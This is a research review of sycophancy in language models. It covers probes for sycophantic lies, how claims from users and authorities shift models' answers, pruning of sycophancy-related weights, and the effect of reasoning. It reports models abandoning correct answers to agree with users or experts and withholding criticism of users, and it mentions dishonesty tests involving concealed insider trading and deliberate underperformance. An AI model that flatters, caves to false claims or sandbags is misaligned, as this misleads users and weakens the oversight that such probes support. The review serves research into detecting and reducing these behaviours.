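A probe for sycophantic agreement may detect only falsehood. This can be tested by training a probe on ordinary true and false statements, with no user opinion in the prompt, and applying it to replies in which a model has given in to a user. If the model represents both kinds of falsehood in the same way, the probe should work on both. That would also be useful to developers, who could catch sycophancy with a lie detector trained on simpler data.

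Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Pandey ran what looks like a similar test and got 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. The probes read different things, which makes the two results easier to reconcile.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues collected statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false. Some of the false statements add "not", some change a number and some swap a name, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting negations. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by a verdict that the action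 is or is not wrong.

For the first four types, the user asks for a fact and the assistant's reply is the statement. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at layer 33 of 80, averaged over the reply's tokens.

To collect the sycophancy data, Ying and colleagues first asked the model questions from the scientific, medical and mathematical parts of MMLU and recorded its answers. They then asked again, with the user introducing themselves as an expert (a Stanford physics professor, for instance) and giving a preferred answer. They count a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model drops its first answer for the user's. Llama did so on only 8.5% of questions.

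In an example from Ying and colleagues' appendix, the model agrees with the user in both the lie and the comparison case. The model's own answer to a question is A. In the lie, the user prefers D and the model answers D. In the comparison case, the user prefers A and the model answers A. A probe therefore cannot tell the two apart by detecting agreement. Ying and colleagues say the model "remains steadfast" in the comparison cases, but this does not mean that it resists a wrong opinion.

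This makes the dataset a good test of the two-direction account, in which sycophantic agreement is a − t and genuine agreement is a + t. The two differ only in the sign of t, so if t is the direction that separates ordinary true statements from false ones, a truth probe should separate these pairs easily.

The label marks a departure from the model's earlier answer, so a model that first answered wrongly could "lie" by switching to the right answer. To address this, Ying and colleagues tried keeping only questions the model had first answered correctly, so that the lie was always false and the comparison reply always true. The results were about the same as when they instead kept answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.5.

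### Where the probes work

Every probe scored above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked on the other four and on some earlier tests of dishonesty, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms, or lies while playing a role.

Probes trained on other kinds of statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, and probes from earlier studies failed too. A probe trained on sycophantic lies also transferred poorly, scoring 0.60 on definitional statements. The numbers depend somewhat on the set-up. With stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small, and without the ethical statements, transfer to sycophancy was 0.62 in Llama-3.3-70B, 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.74 in the base versions of both.

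Transfer also failed on another dataset that Ying and colleagues built, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement violates this instruction, so they label it as the lie. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the probe had learned a fair amount about ordinary truth, but with the labels reversed. The sycophancy result is a different kind of failure, because 0.55 is close to 0.5 with either sign.

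When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them, sycophancy included. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain at a time fails to find it.

### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Across pairs of these datasets, the ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explains only 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56). The cosine is close to zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical statements, where transfer is nearly perfect (AUROC 0.99).

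Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This version explains 98% of the variation.

A small example shows why the weighting matters. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has weights (1, −5). Both probes score examples almost entirely by the first coordinate, because the second hardly varies. Their Mahalanobis cosine is therefore high, at (1 − 0.0025)/(1 + 0.0025), or 0.995, while their ordinary cosine is −24/26, or −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary along fewer than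 100 effective dimensions, so probes can differ in many directions with little effect on their scores.

Ying and colleagues leave a theory of the near-perfect fit to future work, but the formula explains much of the fit. A probe's score is w·h, and w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores over the test data, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between their scores. If probe B was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, then probe A will do well there to the extent that its scores correlate with B's. An R² of 0.98 is therefore about what one should expect, and it does not add independent evidence that sycophancy is represented separately. The result does show that a near-zero ordinary cosine between two trained probes is poor evidence that a network represents two properties separately.

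### General, shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that some truth directions are common to every domain, some are shared by a few and some are specific to one. They tested this by erasing directions and checking what probes could still detect.

In one procedure, researchers trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this to get five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed directions that only some domains share, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions worked well on their own domain and near chance on the rest.

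The other procedure uses LEACE, a method that removes a property from the activations so that no linear probe can detect it better than chance. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type and retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own domains, so directions other than the erased ones also encoded truth there. The probes no longer transferred to some domains but still transferred to others, which suggests that each truth type shares different directions with different other types. Ying and colleagues also fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, and the largest weights went to directions that three to six domains share.

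The evidence is good for specific and partly shared directions but weaker for a general one, because a probe trained on all types of statement can add separate signals together. Suppose ordinary true and false statements sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic agreements sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 0) perfectly separates true from false statements but can't separate honest from sycophantic agreements. The direction (1, 1) does both perfectly, even though this network has no common signal for truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, partly because steering along the general direction did not improve the model's answers.

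With the dishonest-person data included, the joint probe has to score false statements as lies under an ordinary prompt and true statements as lies under the dishonest one. A direction that tracks only whether a statement is true could not do both, so "truth" is the wrong name for the joint direction. It might be a sum of separate signals, or it might track whether a reply departs from what the prompt calls for. A better test for a shared direction would train a probe on every domain except sycophancy and check whether it detects sycophantic lies.

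### What the failed transfer could mean

The simplest version of override predicts that transfer will succeed. If the network keeps one signal for falsehood, and this signal still marks answer D as false while the model gives that answer, a probe for ordinary falsehood should detect the signal. An AUROC near 0.55 is hard to reconcile with this prediction, at least for Llama and at the layer Ying and colleagues chose.

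Revision predicts this kind of failure. If the user's remark has changed the model's judgement, the network would represent D much as it represents A in the comparison case, and a truth probe would score the two alike. The apparent failure would then mean that the probe works, because its score matches what the model now represents, and the "lie" would be an honest mistake. The selection of examples makes this more plausible. Llama gives in less often when it was confident in its first answer and when that answer was correct, so the lies come disproportionately from questions on which a professor's opinion might reasonably change its judgement. The confidence filter reduces this problem, but it still admits answers with a probability just above 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for doubt.

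However, the probe trained on sycophancy itself scored above 0.95. Some difference between giving in and agreeing sincerely must therefore persist into the reply, which rules out strictly blind agreement and any revision that leaves no trace. The difference could be a separate code for sycophantic falsehood, or something milder, such as lower confidence in the answer or a record that the user's suggestion was unexpected. Similarly, a person who has been talked out of an answer may remember having held it without thinking the new one is false.

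The poor transfer may also be due to a difference in format. The truth probes were trained on full sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", whereas the sycophantic replies name a letter. A probe can judge "the best answer is (D)" only if the network has linked the letter to an option and the option to the question, and represents the answer's truth in the same form as it does for a plain sentence. The better transfer in the base models suggests that format is not the only cause. Applying the truth probes to right and wrong letters given without any user opinion would test this directly.

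The scores themselves would also help, because AUROC measures only how the two groups rank against each other. If sycophantic and sincere replies both score as high as ordinary true statements, the result would favour revision. If both score halfway between true and false statements, the probe probably does not work on this kind of reply at all.

### The user's claim and the model's reply

Pandey trained probes on the "Am I correct?" prompts to separate wrong opinions from right ones, using 100 of each, then tested them on 200 different statements that the model had to judge true or false. The AUROC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

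To reconcile these findings with those of Ying and colleagues, Pandey proposes that probes trained on the full residual stream pick up features specific to each task, which makes their weight vectors almost perpendicular (a cosine of about 0.1), while a difference in means captures what the tasks share. But Pandey describes the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 as logistic regressions on the full residual stream, which should fail if this explanation is right. The Mahalanobis result better explains the low cosine, since two probes can be almost perpendicular and still rank examples similarly.

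A more promising place to look is what the two experiments measured.

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Users' right and wrong opinions | Ordinary true and false statements |
| Test data | True/false questions | Replies that agree with the user |
| Tokens read | Last token of the prompt, before the reply | Average over the reply |
| Positive label in the sycophancy data | The user's claim is false | The model has dropped its own answer for the user's |
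| Must the model have given in? | No | Yes |
| Questions behind the sycophancy data | Trivia | Multiple-choice science, medicine and maths |
| AUROC | 0.83–0.85 in three models, 0.61 in a fourth | About 0.55 |

Pandey's probe measures how the network represents the truth of the user's claim at the end of a prompt asking the model to judge it. Ying and colleagues' probes measure how the network represents the truth of the model's reply as the model gives it. If the model agrees with a user who says that Sydney is Australia's capital, the claim and the reply have the same false content, but the network need not represent them the same way. Both sets of results would follow if the network represented "Sydney" as wrong at the end of the question and then, once the model had settled on that answer, processed it much as it processes any other.

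This is a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. Two other explanations look unlikely. The direction of transfer can't explain the gap, since Ying and colleagues got poor results both ways. Size alone can't explain it either, because Llama-3.1-8B behaves like the 70-billion-parameter model and is about as large as two of the models in which Pandey's probe worked. Model family is harder to rule out. None of Pandey's four models is a Llama, and Llama-3.1-8B had the weakest causal overlap between Pandey's sycophancy and true/false tasks.

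Another limitation is that Pandey's labels record whether the user is wrong, not whether the model agreed. The probe in Gemma-2-2B, like Pandey's shared direction, may therefore be detecting that the model is about to answer "no". This is more plausible because the probe scored 0.83 at layer 22 of 26 but only 0.67 at layer 14, and later layers tend to carry more information about the coming output.

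Qwen3-8B is an exception. It agrees with every wrong opinion and is at chance on the true/false questions, yet a probe trained on the opinions still ranks a false statement above a true one 85% of the time. The network's activations evidently contain some information about falsehood that does not affect its answers in either task. A comparison with Ying and colleagues' result would require knowing whether this information is still present while the model writes the word of agreement, but Pandey's measurements stop one token earlier.

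### Datasets with fewer shortcuts

A sycophancy probe can score well by detecting agreement, falsehood or a tone associated with either. Two studies from October 2026 use datasets that each rule out some of these shortcuts.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, using only the tokens of the reply. The positive examples are replies that agree with a user's false claim, and the negative examples are replies that state the truth. In 29% of the negative examples the user was right, so the reply also agrees with the user, and a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify it.

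The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples from the training domains (such as cities and translations) and 0.879 on arithmetic, which it had not seen. A probe that detected only whether the reply repeats the user's claim could score nearly as well on arithmetic. It would rank a sycophantic reply above a truthful one in the 71% of comparisons where the truthful reply contradicts the user, and tie in the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. If the arithmetic examples have the same mix, the best probe only slightly beat this simple detector, and the other four did about as well as it or worse. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of truthful replies, the best probe caught 86% of sycophantic replies in familiar domains and 20% in arithmetic. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not separately score sycophantic agreement against genuine agreement, which would settle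 how much of the result is due to repetition.

In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, every positive example is a false reply and every negative example is a true one, so a perfect detector of false replies would score 1 without representing anything about the user. They also trained deception probes in the same model but tested them only on deception. Running those probes on the sycophancy examples would have directly tested for a shared direction.

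In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, both conversations in each pair contain the same agreeing reply, so agreement cannot help a probe tell them apart. The paper also tries to limit the data to facts the models have learned. It keeps a fact only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, accepts the true statement and rejects the false one, on the assumption that larger models will have learned any fact this one has.

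The filter may be weaker than it looks. It kept 71,708 of about 576,000 pairs of statements, or 12%. A judge that answered yes or no without regard to truth would pass up to 25% of pairs by chance, so the pass rate alone doesn't show that the small model knew the facts it got right. Counting the pairs where it judged both statements wrongly would give an estimate of how many passed by chance.

The probe results suggest that larger models do encode most of these facts. With a million training examples, AUROC exceeded 0.95 in every Qwen2.5 base model from 14 billion parameters upward, and each doubling in model size cut the remaining error by about a quarter. On the plain true and false statements from which the conversations derive, the error fell by only 14% per doubling and never got below 0.05. The plain statements include the many obscure facts that the filter removed, so this difference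 does not show that sycophancy is easier to detect than falsehood.

One of the ten formats rules out another shortcut, checking only whether the value fits the question. In this format, the user says, "I don't think the answer is" followed by a value, and the assistant agrees that it isn't. The agreement is false when the value is correct. A probe that used the shortcut would get this format backwards, and since every fact appears in all ten formats, its AUROC could reach only about 0.90. The larger models' probes do better than that, so they must also reflect the negation, which means the network represents whether the whole claim is true.

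These probes could read every token of the conversation, including the user's turn, and the reply was identical in both versions. The high scores therefore reflect the truth of the claim, as Pandey's do. They provide very little evidence about the truth of the reply, especially since the replies were written in advance and the models never had to give in to the user.

Neither study's main results include the transfer from ordinary falsehoods to sycophancy that Ying and colleagues measured. The data in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* would make it easy to test, because the plain statements and the conversations use the same facts. One could train a probe on the statements and apply it at two points in each conversation, after the user's claim and during the reply. Doing the same with Ying and colleagues' pairs would extend the test to the model's own replies. If the probe classified the user's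 answer as false before the reply but not during it, the network would have represented the error at first and then stopped representing it in that form. If the probe classified the answer as false at neither point, even though it could separate right from wrong letters when no user had given an opinion, revision would be the more natural explanation.

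## Whether sycophancy is a form of ordinary updating on new information

If a model changes its answer in response to a user's remark, it must be treating the remark as some kind of evidence. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy works this way, with the model giving too much weight to an unsupported assertion. They judge how much weight a claim deserves by the support it has when the model reads it, rather than by whether it turns out to be true, because the model isn't given the correct answer.

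The more familiar explanation of sycophancy is that training on human ratings taught models to please users. If so, a false claim should sway a model more when it comes from the user than from anyone else, and more when the user will read the answer. If sycophancy is ordinary updating, the claim should sway the model whatever its source, and most when it comes from the most reliable source.

### The same claim from a better source

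Shapira and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to test two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They added one sentence to questions that a model had answered correctly, endorsing the wrong option that Llama-3.3-70B rated most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, someone without credentials (such as a friend), a professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources, or a lookup tool.

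Every kind of source changed some answers, and credible outside sources changed far more than the user did. In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's, often by a large margin. This is hard to explain if the changes come mainly from a tendency to please the user.

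However, the user usually relays the source's claim. A user who writes that a professor chose (B) presumably wants the model to take (B) seriously, so the model could accept the professor's answer to please the user. The tool condition avoids this problem because the model calls the tool itself and gets the result directly. Tool results were among the most influential claims, so models defer even when no user makes or relays the claim.

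Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that models can even discount what users tell them. They gave four open models a passage supporting the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. On average, the passage corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer answers when it began "I think" than when it began "Here is a reference note".

In Shapira and colleagues' tests, an unsupported claim was more persuasive when it came from the user than from an uncredentialed third party, which favours the familiar explanation. The third party's guess is about as good as the user's, so the difference suggests that models give users some extra weight that has nothing to do with evidence.

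### Credibility is not the same as evidence

Shapira and colleagues also told their models that a source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran a similar test on four other models, in English and four Indian languages. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed to the source's wrong one.

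| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 37.0 |

Gemma and Claude responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, but GPT-5.4 barely did and Qwen did not. In all four models, the word "expert" was more persuasive than an explicit accuracy of 90%. Models switched 41.1% of answers in response to "expert", compared with 12.5% in response to a majority opinion. These models seem to respond more to words associated with credibility than to information about how often a source is right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises work with similar results, including a large test in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance and relied on a source's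 popularity about twice as much as on its reliability.

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how far a claim should move an answer. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. It endorses a given option with probability 0.9 if the option is correct and 0.1/3 if it isn't. Its endorsement should therefore multiply the odds on that option by 27, which adds ln 27, or about 3.3, to the log-odds.

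Shapira and colleagues measured these shifts in two open models. A user's unsupported false assertion added 5.6 to the log-odds in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.4 in Qwen2.5-7B. The same assertion from a source described as reliable added 6.5 and 25.0, respectively. Llama therefore shifted more in response to a user's unsupported assertion than it should have for a source that is right 90% of the time. The comparison is only approximate, because answer probabilities in such models can be extreme and poorly calibrated. It supports the claim that these models give too much weight to users, but it also suggests that they give too much weight to reliable sources.

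### Medical rank and the readability of the correct answer

Models can also distinguish degrees of authority. Joswin and colleagues attached the same wrong hint to medical exam questions and varied the rank of the person giving it. A board-certified physician's hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, while a first-year student's hint had little effect. An earlier study of eleven models, *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), also included correct hints. On one set of medical questions, a physician's hint raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model by 38 points when it was right and lowered it by 36 when it was wrong. The two effects are about the same size, as they would be if the model were updating on a trusted source.

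These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a user's claimed expertise makes almost no difference. Joswin and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that Wang and colleagues described skill levels instead of recognised professional roles, but this is only partly right, because their advanced users include a professor of computer science. The mismatch between the users' expertise and the questions is a better explanation, and it makes the null result compatible with updating, because a computer scientist's view on biology deserves little extra weight. The users also claimed the expertise themselves, which is weaker evidence than a credential attributed to someone else, at least if the model accepts the attribution.

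The order of the prompt may contribute to why rank matters in one study and not in the other. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. This finding alone does not explain the difference between the two studies, but it is also a problem for the updating account, because a claim is equally good evidence in either position.

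Rank also affects whether probes can read the correct answer inside the model. In Gemma, Joswin and colleagues' probes fail almost completely on answers that the physician's hint flipped. They fail less completely on answers flipped by people of lower rank, and they work almost perfectly when the model keeps its answer despite the hint. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the erasure of the correct answer grows with rank.

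If the probes mainly detected the upcoming letter, they should fail on every flipped answer, regardless of who gave the hint. The difference between ranks therefore needs another explanation. After a student's hint, the model may favor the wrong letter only slightly over the correct one. The sample is also small, with 68 questions for the first-year student.

Joswin and colleagues also looked for a general signal of authority. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. Adding this difference back to the run without a hint flipped 63% to 82% of the answers, but adding the average difference over all questions flipped at most 7%. They infer that the model has no general direction for trusting a source more. But at such a late layer, information about the hinted letter probably causes most of the flip, and averaging largely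 cancels it because the letter varies between questions. The average could still contain a credibility signal that only has an effect when combined with a particular answer.

### When only a grader sees the answer

The user normally both makes the claim and reads the reply. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false claim and changed who would see the answer. They told the model in one prompt that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The false claim shifted answers by similar amounts in both conditions.

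This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer and had them play a game for points. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice was therefore RELAY when the user was the audience and SAFE when only the grader was. The checks confirmed that the models could identify the audience and act on that information.

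The test is limited because both prompts told the model that only factual correctness affected its score, so neither gave it a reason to seek approval. More importantly, a trained habit need not depend on the audience. Training on human ratings rewards replies written for a user, so the model never practises answering when the user won't see the reply. It could learn to favour the answer a user names, and would then do so even when only a grader sees the reply. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the model predicts the user's reaction in each conversation, but it provides very little evidence about whether rewards for approval created the habit.

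The audience does seem to matter for moral judgements. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models judged each post as an account by an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as a message from the user. When replying to the user, they withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. Criticising the user but not the narrator was much rarer. Only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, so the change of task may explain part of the difference. Even so, the view that sycophancy is ordinary updating is more convincing for factual claims than for criticism of the user.

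### Resisting users and accepting corrections

If sycophancy is updating with too much weight on the user, models that resist users may also resist good corrections. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when the user endorsed it and when a credible source did. In half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the endorsed answer was correct.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. With a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejects most claims from credible sources, including correct ones. It mostly changes its answers less often. It does not seem better at distinguishing strong support from weak support, since its rate rises by only 6 points when the source improves, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5.

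A model that is more confident in its first answers could resist claims from both users and sources. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using system prompts and, in two open models, steering. As the models adopted fewer of the users' answers, they also adopted fewer of the sources' answers, with correlations of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. The prompts may explain part of this. One told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and a model could reasonably apply that instruction to a professor's answer relayed by the user.

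Ma and colleagues found that training models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence often made them worse at learning from evidence. In the three models where the training worked, at least one measure of learning from evidence fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 points less often but also used a supporting passage to correct its errors 54 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, the model gave in 42 points less often and used evidence 10 points more often. Training Llama-3.1-8B on both goals together improved both on three of the four datasets, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

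A model can also reject users' correct suggestions too often. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct suggestions.

The cost of stubbornness depends on how often the model is wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula. If a model first answers a share a of questions correctly, then abandons a share k of those answers after a challenge and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

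Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of questions correctly. When challenged, it changed 13.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 43.2% of its errors, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The challenge was only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no new evidence, so the corrections came from reconsidering the question. The model had up to 1,024 tokens for its reply. When limited to 96, it corrected only 12.3% of its errors, and the challenge no longer improved its accuracy.

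Lee also found that a probe trained to predict which wrong answers a model would correct helped predict which correct answers it would abandon, but only when replies were short. Shapira and colleagues' tests on commercial models required only an option letter, as did the tests by Ravikiran and Vohra and by Joswin and colleagues. Some of the link between sycophancy and updating may therefore exist only in models that have no room to reason.

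### Removing a thousand weights

Sycophancy and updating on new information could rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. To test whether they share one, Shapira and colleagues removed weights that support sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checked whether the models also became worse at updating.

For each model, they collected 512 exchanges in which it had given in to a user. In half of them the user endorsed a wrong answer, and in the other half the user only doubted the correct one. The loss ℓ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply, so a higher loss means that the reply is less likely. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, and multiplying this by the slope of the loss predicts the effect:

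predicted change in loss = −w ∂ℓ/∂w

If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.4, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.2, which makes the reply about 18% less likely, though real single weights have far smaller effects. The weight's pruning score is the average estimated change in loss over the 512 exchanges.

To protect other behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used a second score. They calculated the same quantity on 512 neutral questions and ordinary instructions, but averaged its absolute value, because a weight that helps some replies and harms others could otherwise average to zero and look unimportant.

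They protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores in each weight matrix. They then ranked the remaining weights within each matrix by pruning score and set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in the whole network to zero, about one weight in ten million. The formula considers weights one at a time and can miss interactions between them, so they used it only to choose which weights to prune and took their evidence from the pruned model's behaviour.

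The effect also appeared under kinds of pressure that were not used to choose the weights. The table shows how often the models gave in on new questions, as a percentage.

| Pressure from the user | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or doubt, in the original wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Belief or doubt, in more natural wording | 54.2 | 35.7 | 53.5 | 31.6 |
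| A wish for a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Pushback after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| An argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

As a control, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices, which changed none of these rates by more than about half a point. The targeted pruning left most general abilities within a few points of their original level. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

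They lost some of their ability to accept corrections. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds in the direction it supported.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
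| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

In Llama, pruning removed 35% of the effect of a user's false assertion but 53% of the effect of a reliable source's correction, so it weakened the useful behaviour more. In Qwen, it removed 42% of the harmful effect and 25% of the useful one. The pruned weights were chosen without any examples of reliable sources, so the drop in the useful effect is good evidence that sycophancy and updating share part of a mechanism.

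The same intervention had no consistent effect on excessively positive feedback or on validation of users' feelings and moral views. This is further evidence that factual agreement and flattery are separate.

### What the shared weights leave unexplained

A user who writes "I'd be pleased if you said (B)" has given the model no reason to think that (B) is correct. Llama nevertheless went along with wishes about as often as with stated beliefs, and Qwen went along with wishes much more often. If these models were only giving too much weight to evidence, wishes should have had little effect. Perhaps they treat the wish as an instruction, or favour any option that the prompt presents positively. Pruning also made wishes less effective, so the pruned weights evidently support something broader than updating on evidence. Shapira and colleagues did not report this test on the commercial models,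 where it would be a useful check on their account.

They also repeated the weight selection using only claims from reliable sources, which recovered 30% of the original 1,000 weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while selecting weights for recalling trivia recovered about 1%. The overlap with the reliable-source selection is therefore far too large to come from factual recall alone, but it is less than half the overlap between the two sycophancy selections.

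The remaining weights might respond specifically to users, which would leave some room for a selective repair. They might also reflect differences in wording, or rank just below the cutoff in the other selection. One test would be to remove only the weights selected for sycophancy but not for reliable sources. If the models then resisted users but still accepted reliable corrections, part of the mechanism would be specific to users.

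### Why an intact truth signal may not be enough

Removing the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found left accuracy on plain questions largely intact, which suggested that the heads form a separable route. Plain questions contain no claim from anyone, however, so they don't test whether the model can still use claims in its prompt. The pruned models also keep most of their accuracy on plain questions, yet they respond less to reliable corrections. A route can therefore be separate from factual recall and still carry information that the model needs from its prompt. Nobody has shown whether the opinion heads are part of this shared mechanism.

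None of these experiments measures a truth direction, so they do not show whether the user's claim changes what the model represents as true. Even if it does not, developers could not always rely on that representation to block users' errors. Blocking claims the model represents as false works when the model's own answer is right, but when its answer is wrong, developers would probably block the user's correction too.

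Lee steered models towards keeping their first answer only when an internal estimate indicated that the answer was right. Steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised accuracy after a challenge by 6.9 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The actual estimates had an AUROC of 0.81, and steering with them raised accuracy by at most 0.4 and 1.0 points, respectively.

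To accept corrections to its own answer, a model also needs to represent how well supported a claim is, separately from whether the claim seems true. Llama-3.1-8B appears to make little use of such a representation, since a false claim from a reliable source shifts its answers only slightly more than an unsupported one from a user. Blocking the user's influence in such a model would probably also block much of the influence of more reliable sources.

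## How agreement develops during written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far required an immediate answer, so the user's opinion could affect it only within a single forward pass. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes input for those that follow. The opinion can then affect the answer directly, through attention to the user's sentence, or indirectly, through reasoning text that the opinion has already influenced. The model may also favor the correct answer for several sentences and then stop favoring it.

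### Answering with and without reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 3,000 questions with right answers, from mathematics to common misconceptions, and about 3,000 without, such as moral dilemmas. Each prompt included the user's opinion, a suggestion from "a Stanford professor", or neither, and asked for either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning. On the questions with right answers, the suggested option was always wrong and never the one the model had chosen without a suggestion. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for the suggested one, as a percentage.

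| Model | User, immediate | User, with reasoning | Professor, immediate | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the models, in some cases by a lot, but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is less informative for o3-mini because it reasons in hidden tokens even when told to answer at once.

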